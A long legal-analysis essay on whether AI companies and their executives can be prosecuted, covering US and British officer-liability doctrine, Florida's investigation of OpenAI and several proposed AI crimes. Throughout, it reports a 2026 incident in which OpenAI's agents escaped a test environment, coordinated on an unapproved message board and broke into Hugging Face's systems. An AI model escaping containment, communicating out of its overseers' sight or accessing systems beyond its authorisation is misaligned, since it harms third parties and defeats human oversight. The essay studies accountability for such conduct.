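Executives are easier to prosecute for what they say, because a lie is the executive's own act. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstruction and of concealing a crime. He had not caused the hack of Uber, but he hid it from federal regulators who were already investigating the company. An executive at an AI company who hid an AI agent's break-in from investigators could also face an obstruction charge, even if nobody had committed a crime in the break-in itself.

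### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a company officer in the United States who had the power to prevent certain violations can be guilty of them without having known about them. The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them to other states. Some were mislabelled and one was adulterated. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on whether his company was guilty. Justice Felix Frankfurter did not think this undermined the conviction, and suggested that the jurors might have wanted a person to suffer the penalty instead of adding to the company's running costs.

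The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It held that the federal food and drug law did not require "awareness of some wrongdoing", and that everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. Frankfurter admitted that this could be harsh, but he thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the rules rather than on customers, who could do nothing to protect themselves. He left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees had a responsible share. The dissenters objected that guilt is personal, and that nobody had shown Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

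The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) gave a clearer test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the agency wrote to him again in January 1972. Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the vice president in Baltimore was dealing with it. In March the inspectors found that conditions had improved but some food was still contaminated by rodents.

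Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Because the title of president is not enough by itself, prosecutors have to show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so.

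An officer can argue in defence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. The officer must produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it. A president whose company's refrigerated food spoiled in a citywide power cut might succeed with this defence. Park could not easily use it, because mostly the same people oversaw sanitation in both cities, and the letter about Philadelphia had warned him that they were not doing it properly.

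### Can such an officer go to prison?

Neither man was imprisoned. Dotterweich was fined $1,500 and given 60 days of probation, and Park was fined $250. The punishment was heavier in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. Inspectors found live rodents near the hens, and manure piled to the rafters in one building.

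Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, a less serious crime than a felony. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent the sales but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government had found no evidence that they did. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that it was unconstitutional to imprison people for an offence committed without a guilty mind.

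The DeCosters lost by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy reasoned that the law was punishing them for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts, and that three months was a relatively short sentence. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. In his view, *Park* requires negligence before a court can convict an officer over a subordinate's violation. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because nobody had proved that the DeCosters had a guilty mind.

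The decision is weaker support for imprisoning blameless executives than it first appears. Two of the three judges, Gruender and Beam, saw serious constitutional problems with imprisoning someone purely for a subordinate's conduct. The DeCosters were also far from blameless. Their hens and barns had been testing positive for years, and the trial judge found that they knew employees had bribed an inspector. An executive who had taken every reasonable precaution would have a much stronger appeal.

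### Why the doctrine does not cover AI in general

The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes officers answerable for certain offences that their companies commit, but the law must first define an offence, as food and drug law does. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also list "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge, although most crimes under those Acts still require knowledge or negligence.

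The food and drug law can apply to an AI system that is a medical device. If a company sold X-ray-reading software that violated the device rules, prosecutors could charge the officer responsible for compliance without proving that the officer knew about the violation. But no federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model, so there is usually no violation that an officer could be charged with failing to prevent. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its penalties are civil and apply to the company.

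A judge could not fill this gap by extending *Park*, because the justices in *Dotterweich* and *Park* were interpreting an Act of Congress that already punished anyone who shipped or stored bad food and drugs. A legislature would have to write the offence for AI.

### Officers in Britain

British statutes usually state when an officer is also guilty of a company's offence. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an officer is guilty if the company commits an offence with the officer's "consent or connivance", or because of the officer's "neglect". An officer consents by knowing about the breach and agreeing to it, and connives by knowing about it and letting it continue. Neglect means failing to do something that the officer's job required, even without knowing about the breach. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

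The Act protects the public as well as employees. If a warehouse robot crushed a visitor after a director had ignored several reports of faulty sensors, prosecutors could charge the company with exposing the visitor to danger and the director with neglect. The Act would not cover an AI agent that stole data, because nobody's health or safety was at risk. The statutes on fraud and bribery are narrower. An officer is guilty of the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it, so neglect is not enough.

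A different rule determines when a manager's crime makes the company guilty. British courts traditionally required the criminal to be part of the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company excluded almost everyone below the board. Since December 2023, a company has also been guilty of fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending this rule to all crimes. Prosecutors still have to find a human manager who committed the crime, so the rule would not make a company guilty of what its AI agent did alone.

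The Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media, search engines and some chatbots, creates a few offences for managers. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's demands for information. That manager commits a crime if the company ignores a demand or gives false answers and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Officers can also be guilty if, through their consent, connivance or neglect, the company disobeys certain Ofcom orders to protect children. These offences mostly punish defiance of the regulator, so a manager does not commit one merely because a chatbot harms somebody.

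### Was the attack on Hugging Face a crime?

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The table shows how each element applies to the break-in of July 2026.

| What prosecutors must prove | What happened |
|---|---|
| The defendant accessed a computer | OpenAI's agents did, though OpenAI could dispute that their acts were its own |
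| The Act protects that computer | Almost any computer connected to the internet qualifies |
| The access was unauthorised | Hugging Face had not given permission |
| The access yielded information | The agents reached internal datasets and credentials |
| The defendant intended the access | By OpenAI's account, nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face |

The last element is the main obstacle. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack targets inside the test, which OpenAI was entitled to attack, but did not intend them to hack anything else.

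Prosecutors would meet the same difficulty with two offences in the Act that seem easier to prove. One covers recklessly causing damage, and the other requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but both apply only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would not help either, because it requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised.

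Charging the company instead of an officer does not solve the problem of proving a guilty mind. A company acquires a guilty mind from the people who work for it, and an AI agent is not an employee. Some American courts have let prosecutors add together what several employees knew. Prosecutors could try to combine the knowledge of the team that saw an agent misbehave in May with that of the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. That might show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but not that it intended a break-in.

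An officer would be even harder to prosecute. Aiding and abetting would require the officer to have wanted the break-in to succeed. The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not apply to hacking, and if the company committed no offence, the officer had none to prevent. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Officers who missed a warning because two teams did not talk to each other do not meet that test.

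Florida's September request for an injunction in its civil case cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into other people's servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). Not knowing what its agents are attacking makes a company look careless, which helps a negligence claim, but it makes a prosecution under the hacking law harder because the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody knew.

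If staff discovered an agent inside a stranger's network and let it continue for an hour to see what it would do, prosecutors could plausibly argue that the access was intentional from the time of discovery, and could name the people who allowed it.

### Could recklessness be enough?

Some state crimes require only recklessness or criminal negligence, not intent. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. A criminally negligent person fails to notice such a risk, and the failure must be much worse than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable for damages in a civil suit. States use these standards mainly for deaths and physical danger. The July attack did not injure anyone, so manslaughter and reckless endangerment do not fit. Laws against recklessly damaging property generally concern physical objects, and California's hacking law requires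 the defendant to access a computer "knowingly".

If escaped agents had instead shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, earlier cases over dangerous products suggest that a manslaughter charge would be possible but hard to prove. Just Security recounts how Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known of the flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company testing it. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but an AI agent that runs overnight may have no one supervising it.

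The best precedent for a prosecutor is the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway. People had repeatedly warned Knoller about them, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. California's highest court held that a person who knowingly endangers another person's life can be guilty of murder without intending to kill.

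According to OpenAI, nobody had told its leaders about the earlier incidents by early July. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so that charge would probably fail even if a patient had died. Criminal negligence would fit better because it does not require awareness, but prosecutors would have to show a gross departure from reasonable care in an industry with few settled standards.

An executive who approved a similar test without monitoring would now find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk. Executives across the industry know that agents can escape from a test and attack third parties, much as Park already knew about the unsanitary conditions at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse when he heard about those in Baltimore.

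### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

The best-known American criminal investigation of an AI developer concerns ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The gunman killed two people and wounded six in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a general investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026, after the release of ChatGPT records linked to the shooting (WPTV). He announced a criminal investigation on 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's chat logs.

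Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's theory is that ChatGPT acted as an accomplice. He alleges that it gave Ikner specific advice on weapons, timing and location, and he is considering charges against the corporation, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). In Florida, a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", Uthmeier said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). He accepts that ChatGPT is not a person, but says his office still has a duty to investigate. OpenAI denies responsibility and says it gave information to the police on its own initiative (Newsday).

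Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. A human who gave the same answers would be an accomplice only if they intended to help with a shooting. Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A shop assistant who answers a stranger's questions about ammunition is not guilty of murder if the stranger turns out to be a killer. Even if ChatGPT had understood Ikner's plan, prosecutors would need either a legal basis for attributing that understanding to OpenAI or an employee who shared Ikner's intent.

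A charge based on culpable negligence looks more promising. In Florida, culpable negligence means a reckless disregard for other people's safety, and causing a death through it is manslaughter. Prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to help violent users and did far too little about it. They would also have to persuade a jury to blame the company for a death that a gunman chose to cause.

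The records that Florida demanded suit this theory at least as well as the accomplice theory. They include OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten violence, its rules on reporting possible crimes to the police, and charts naming its executives and senior managers as of three dates. The charts could help prosecutors find out who was responsible for what. Erie Meyer, a former federal technology official, writes in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) that the criminal investigation covers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the attorney general's announcement names only the company and its chatbot.

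Meyer wants prosecutors to ask what executives knew and when, as the government did with tobacco companies. She cites a report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account of a person who later allegedly killed eight people in British Columbia, and that the company decided not to act even though alarmed staff recommended acting. Such evidence would be very important to a recklessness charge, because it concerns a warning about one particular user. It would do little to support an accomplice charge, because it would not prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the killings. Tobacco is also an awkward model for prosecution, because the Justice Department's case against the cigarette makers was civil.

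By late September, Florida had not announced charges against OpenAI or any of its officers. The investigation was still open on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). This suggests that he doubts existing law is enough, although a prosecutor can also want a clearer law for future cases while pursuing a current one.

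### Suing executives for damages

Florida's civil suit seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm caused by ChatGPT, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). An officer owes damages for a wrong that he or she committed, directed or took part in, even while working for the company. A chief executive who never heard about a missing safeguard is therefore much less likely to be held liable than one who ordered its removal. The Raines, who are also suing Altman over their son's death, allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing, and if they can prove this, their case against him can rest on his own actions rather than his job title.

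Florida's claims of misrepresentation are probably the easiest to bring against Altman personally, because he has often spoken publicly about the safety of OpenAI's products. The state would still need to identify a false statement of his and, for fraud, prove that he knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. Consumer protection law can apply more broadly. Florida's courts give great weight to the federal version, under which an officer may have to pay if he or she had authority to control a deceptive practice and knew about it or was recklessly indifferent to it. This test resembles the one in *Park* but also requires knowledge or recklessness.

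Shareholders can also sue officers and directors for ignoring serious warnings about the business. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders generally have to show bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness. Such a suit is over the company's own loss, and the officers would owe the money to the company, so a shareholder suit over the July attack would not compensate Hugging Face.

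## What would the proposed AI crimes punish?

Probably nobody would be convicted under existing law for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Several politicians have proposed new crimes for AI, but they differ on what to punish. One proposal would punish a developer for leaving out reasonable protections against hacking, while another would punish people for building certain models, even if the models never harmed anyone. The table compares four proposals from politicians with the offence Slabe suggests.

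| Proposal | Who could face charges | Conduct | Guilty mind | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developer: lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking. Operator: running an agent that causes hacking damage | Developer: knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Operator: knew that it would recklessly cause damage | No separate defence reported; prosecutors must show that a developer's safeguards were inadequate | Probably that of existing hacking law, up to ten years for most first offences |
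| Florida attorney general's proposal | Companies that own, control or distribute an AI system | The system takes part in a crime | Not announced | Not announced | Fines, payments to victims, court monitoring, suspension in Florida |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Any person or company | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary | 20 years in prison; a company could lose its existence |
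| GUARD Act, as introduced | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot | Offering one that may solicit minors sexually, or that encourages suicide, self-injury or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None stated | Fine of $100,000 per offence |
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | A company that develops and deploys an AI system | The system causes harm above a set threshold | None for prosecutors to prove | The company proves that it took reasonable precautions | Left to the legislature |

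### Hacking by AI agents

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act requires intentional access, and that requirement is the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI over the July attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, saying that intent was a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

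*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the two proposed offences. A developer would be guilty if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be guilty if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

A developer's knowledge would rarely be in dispute, because the leading developers test how well their models can hack. So a trial would mostly concern the safeguards. The developer offence also seems broader than Hawley described. He told the hearing that companies should answer for making a product "in a reckless kind of way", and a reckless person is aware of the danger. Under the wording that 葉 reports, a developer that carelessly overlooked the danger could also be guilty.

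Developers could object that nobody has told them what counts as a reasonable safeguard. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and AI has few agreed safety standards. Juries judge reasonableness in other criminal cases, such as fatal driving, but drivers have speed limits and a licence test to guide them. The objection is strongest when a company is testing something new, and much weaker when the company omits a precaution it already uses elsewhere, as OpenAI did with its monitoring in the July test.

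The bill would let both the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute these offences. This would be unusual, since federal prosecutors normally bring federal criminal cases. Most state attorneys general are elected politicians, and they could choose which of several companies to charge, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models, as Slabe notes. A prosecutor who charged only the least popular company might have a sound case and still be treating it unfairly.

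Murphy wants executives to face punishment too, and 葉 reports that he said they could go to jail. But the offences apply to developers and operators, and the developer is usually a company. To convict an executive, prosecutors would probably have to show that the executive personally ran the agent or deliberately helped in the offence. The engineer who starts a test is in a sense its operator, so the bill could expose a junior employee to prosecution more directly than the manager who set the deadline or cut the monitoring budget. Congress could prevent this by limiting personal charges to people with the authority to stop the test.

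Graham reports that the senators have introduced the bill, but it has poor prospects. According to Roll Call, Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and two other Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

### Chatbots that help criminals

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced his proposal on 8 September, when his office was already investigating and suing OpenAI. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes his statement that "AI is not a silent tool" because it "picks the hour, chooses the place". The proposal would apply to companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that participates in a crime. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate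 Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), these could include any company with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

Uthmeier wants to punish the company. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that he conceded you "can't lock up a company". A convicted company could instead have to pay fines and compensate victims, or submit to a court-appointed monitor. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also lists suspension in the state, which would probably worry a large developer more than a fine.

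The most important question is what a company must have known to be guilty. That is still open because Uthmeier's office did not release the full legislative language with the announcement. If the law requires no knowledge, a developer with excellent filters would be guilty whenever a criminal got a useful answer past them. If it requires intent to help with the crime, prosecutors will face the same difficulty as in Florida's current investigation of OpenAI. A workable rule between these might make it a crime for a company to know that its chatbot regularly gives a particular kind of dangerous help and do nothing about it.

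The word "participates" is also vague. A chatbot that tells a burglar when the sun sets has helped with a burglary, but a newspaper that prints sunset times could give the same help. Nearly every popular chatbot will at some point have given a criminal useful information, so an elected prosecutor could find grounds to investigate almost any AI company. Britain reduces this danger in bribery cases by requiring a senior, unelected prosecutor to approve each one. Florida's legislature could add a similar safeguard when it considers the proposal. Its next regular session begins in March 2027.

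The proposal was written with human criminals in mind. It fits the Florida State University shooting, in which prosecutors have charged a man with murder, much better than the attack on Hugging Face, where there may have been no crime for the agents to participate in. A more conventional Senate bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would punish people who use AI to impersonate somebody for money (WGMD, *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*), but not the makers of the AI.

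### Building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban systems far more capable than people and pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

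The bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the second covers one that could devise a plan to destroy humanity, or to strip people of their power, and then execute it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of the plan by Sanders and Casar, used a looser version of the first definition. It covered any system that matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

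*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a technology blogger's critique, argues that no existing model comes close to meeting either definition. That is doubtful for the first definition, because the best models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming. Whether they meet it depends on which people and which tasks a court chooses for the comparison. Beating the average adult at most office work is a much lower bar than beating the best specialist in each field. The second definition is hard to apply because nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could overthrow humanity. Prosecutors would have to rely on experts' predictions, and an engineer could not be sure in advance whether a project was legal.

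The pause is much clearer than the ban. A company can calculate roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so people would usually know when they were about to break the law. It would still be unclear whether smaller changes to an existing model counted as work on an advanced system. The pause would probably also lead to prosecutions sooner than the ban, because it would begin at once.

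According to Sanders and Casar, anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as court-ordered dissolution. The summary includes no mental-state requirement, but a judge would probably add one. As Slabe notes, the Supreme Court presumes that a serious crime requires fault. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), for example, it held that a man could not be guilty of having an unregistered machine gun unless he knew his rifle could fire automatically. On that reasoning, an engineer whose manager lied about the size of a training run would have a defence.

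An engineer who knew the project's true size and kept working could go to prison, even if the chief executive had given the order. Ganglani objects to exposing researchers to that risk. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and few people would excuse a physicist who knowingly helped to build an illegal bomb on someone else's orders. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how dangerous one thinks the next generation of models will be. If the danger is less certain than a bomb's, it would be fairer to reserve the long sentences for people who could have cancelled the project and to give engineers legal protection for refusing to work on it.

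Some of the people at risk under the bill support it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) names a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's backers. He also reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Chatbots and children

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) appeared the day before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors. As introduced, the bill consists mostly of civil rules, including age checks and a ban on companion chatbots for minors, but it would also create two crimes. Both apply to anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot, knowing of the danger or recklessly disregarding it.

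The first crime concerns a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexual conduct, or to create sexual images. No child has to be harmed. The bill does not say how large the risk must be. Read literally, it would make a developer guilty for keeping a chatbot online after tests showed one failure in 100,000 conversations, because the developer would know that some risk existed. Judges might avoid this result by requiring a "substantial" risk, but Congress could easily add that word to the bill.

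The second crime concerns chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. It would cover a case like Adam Raine's if his parents' allegations were true and prosecutors could prove that OpenAI knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it. The bill as introduced protects adults as well as children. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from Hawley's office, describes the provision more narrowly, as covering chatbots that solicit minors to harm themselves or others.

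Neither crime carries a prison term. The maximum fine is $100,000 per offence, but the criminal provisions do not define what counts as one offence. If releasing a dangerous chatbot is a single offence, the fine would be negligible for a large developer. If each dangerous conversation is a separate offence, a thousand of them could bring $100 million in fines. An engineer could be guilty as well as the company, though the company might pay the engineer's fine.

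The GUARD Act has advanced further than the other federal proposals in the table. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe takes a British law against corporate fraud as a model. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, if a salesman at a large energy company lies to customers about prices to win business, the company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud even if no director knew. Prosecutors must prove that somebody associated with the company, such as an employee or agent, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The company can then avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain already had similar offences for bribery and for helping people to evade tax.

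Slabe would adapt this structure to AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a model internally would count as deploying it, so a company could be liable for a prototype it never sold. The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, assisting or encouraging such harm.

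The AI offence would be broader than section 199, under which a company is guilty only if a human first commits fraud, which is already a serious wrong. Slabe drops this requirement because an AI system cannot have a guilty mind in law, and because prosecutors would otherwise have to fit its behaviour into crimes written for people. Without it, the harm threshold would have to separate criminal cases from ordinary accidents, and a legislature that set the threshold too low would turn many product liability claims into possible crimes.

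The offence also applies only to a defendant who both developed and deployed the system, so a bank that rented a model and set it up badly would seem to be outside it. Slabe is mainly concerned with the companies that build the most powerful models, and he says responsible ones would have little to worry about.

That reassurance depends on the reversed burden of proof. Prosecutors ordinarily have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company was careless, but under Slabe's proposal the company would have to show that it had more likely than not been careful. If the evidence about its precautions were evenly balanced, the jury would have to convict, whereas it would have to acquit in an ordinary trial. Slabe's reason for the reversal is that the company holds the evidence, which is a good reason in a field where outsiders see so little. It is less convincing when the dispute is over what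 a reasonable precaution would have been, because the company may know no more about that than anyone else.

American courts might accept this reversal of the burden of proof. The Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state could make a murder defendant prove a partial defence of extreme emotional disturbance. But prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime, and a defence lawyer would argue that carelessness is an element of Slabe's offence, quoting his description of it as in substance "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed".

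His American precedents do not go quite as far as his proposal. He cites *Park*, but that case requires prosecutors to disprove an officer's claim that he was powerless. He also cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. That crime punishes a company for poor precautions, but only if prosecutors prove that the failure was wilful.

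Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, under which even a careful company would be guilty. One reason is that the Supreme Court has largely confined such liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. He also argues that a conviction would condemn a company less effectively if the company was ready to prove it had done everything right. This second reason is persuasive because public condemnation is much of what he wants from a criminal trial, and civil law can already provide compensation. He would still allow strict liability for simple regulatory duties, such as meeting a deadline for reporting an incident.

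The lack of agreed safety standards is a problem here too. Britain's 2023 Act handled a similar problem sensibly by requiring the government to publish guidance on fraud prevention before section 199 took effect. The guidance appeared in November 2024, and companies had until September 2025 to act on it. An American legislature could likewise have an agency publish guidance on testing, isolation and monitoring before any AI prosecutions began.

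Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave, not to increase prosecutions. British experience with bribery supports his expectation. Skansen Interiors, a small London contractor, fought such a charge at trial after reporting the bribery itself. It argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate procedures, but a jury convicted it in 2018. By then it had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

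Slabe's proposal would punish the company but not its executives. He does not oppose personal liability in general. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers. A legislature that adopted his AI offence could also make officers liable if they knowingly allowed the company's failure, as many British statutes do.

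### Calls to punish executives

Some public figures want AI executives to be personally liable as well as their companies. They include the economist Dean Baker and Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol. In a commentary for Fortune, Tsetis (2026) complains that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while their companies pay any penalties. For such a large company, he writes, a fine is "just another line item".

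Tsetis would hold leaders responsible when they know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, ignore their safety teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, because nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. Limiting responsibility to knowing misconduct answers much of the objection about fair notice, since a person who knowingly hides a danger can hardly claim to be surprised that it is wrong. But he also includes leaders who underfund their safety teams, which fits this limit badly. Reasonable people disagree about how much money is enough, and a court would need some evidence that the executive knew the budget was dangerously low.

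To support his case, he writes that legal responsibility for his supplements kept him awake at night. But he worked under a harsher rule than the one he proposes. American food and drug law covers supplements, so under the responsible corporate officer doctrine he could have been guilty of selling a contaminated batch even if he did not know it was contaminated. His experience therefore supports a rule like the one in *Park* better than one limited to knowing disregard.

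### Who could have been convicted over the July attack?

The US Constitution bars punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted, so none of these proposals could apply to the July attack. If the Hawley-Murphy bill had already been in force, OpenAI could have been guilty as a developer. It plainly knew that its agents could hack, so prosecutors would still have needed to prove that its safeguards were unreasonable. They would have pointed to the missing monitoring, and OpenAI would have answered that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, about 700 agents carried out the attack, and more than 1,200 had used an unapproved message board. The scale of the messaging would have helped prosecutors argue that ordinary monitoring should have caught it.

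A charge against OpenAI as the agents' operator would be weaker, because OpenAI says nobody expected the agents to attack an outside company. That lack of knowledge would also protect its executives and the engineers who ran the test.

Under Slabe's offence, only OpenAI could be guilty. Prosecutors would have to show that the harm to Hugging Face exceeded the threshold, which would be easy if the law counted the cost of rebuilding computer systems and difficult if it required deaths or injuries. OpenAI would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. This would be hard because OpenAI itself found that ChatGPT's normal set-up made break-ins far rarer, although the company could argue that a test of dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards. A conviction is more likely than under the senators' bill because OpenAI would lose if the jury had real doubt about whether its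 precautions were reasonable.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the crime would be the training, whether or not an attack followed. If OpenAI had trained the prototype during the pause and used more than 10²⁵ operations, the crime would have been complete before the agents escaped the test environment. OpenAI could face dissolution, and the executives who approved the training and the engineers who knowingly carried it out could face prison.

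If OpenAI's account is accurate, its leaders did not know about the agents' earlier misbehaviour, so probably no one there would be criminally liable under Tsetis's limit. An executive who had read a report of the May incident and let the tests continue without monitoring would be much more likely to be liable.

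## How could the threat of prosecution change an executive's decisions?

If OpenAI's executives had feared prosecution in July, they might have insisted on better monitoring of the test. They might also have avoided reading any report of the May incident. Economic theory can explain both reactions and suggests which laws would encourage better monitoring without encouraging executives to stay uninformed.

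### Weighing the gain against the risk

Suppose an executive must choose between releasing a model now and spending six months on further safety tests. She gains b by releasing it now, but there is a probability p that a court will convict her for it, and a conviction would leave her worse off by s. The threat of prosecution deters her from releasing it now if p × s is greater than b. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) calls p × s the "expected punishment cost".

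In this invented example, b is a $5 million share grant that the executive receives only if she releases the model by the end of the year. She would pay $50 million to avoid a conviction, counting the prison term, the end of her career and the disgrace, so s is $50 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that the model causes serious harm, a 20 per cent chance that prosecutors then trace the decision to her and charge her, and a 25 per cent chance that a jury then convicts her. Multiplying these gives a p of 1 per cent. The expected punishment is therefore $500,000, a tenth of the grant, so she releases the model.

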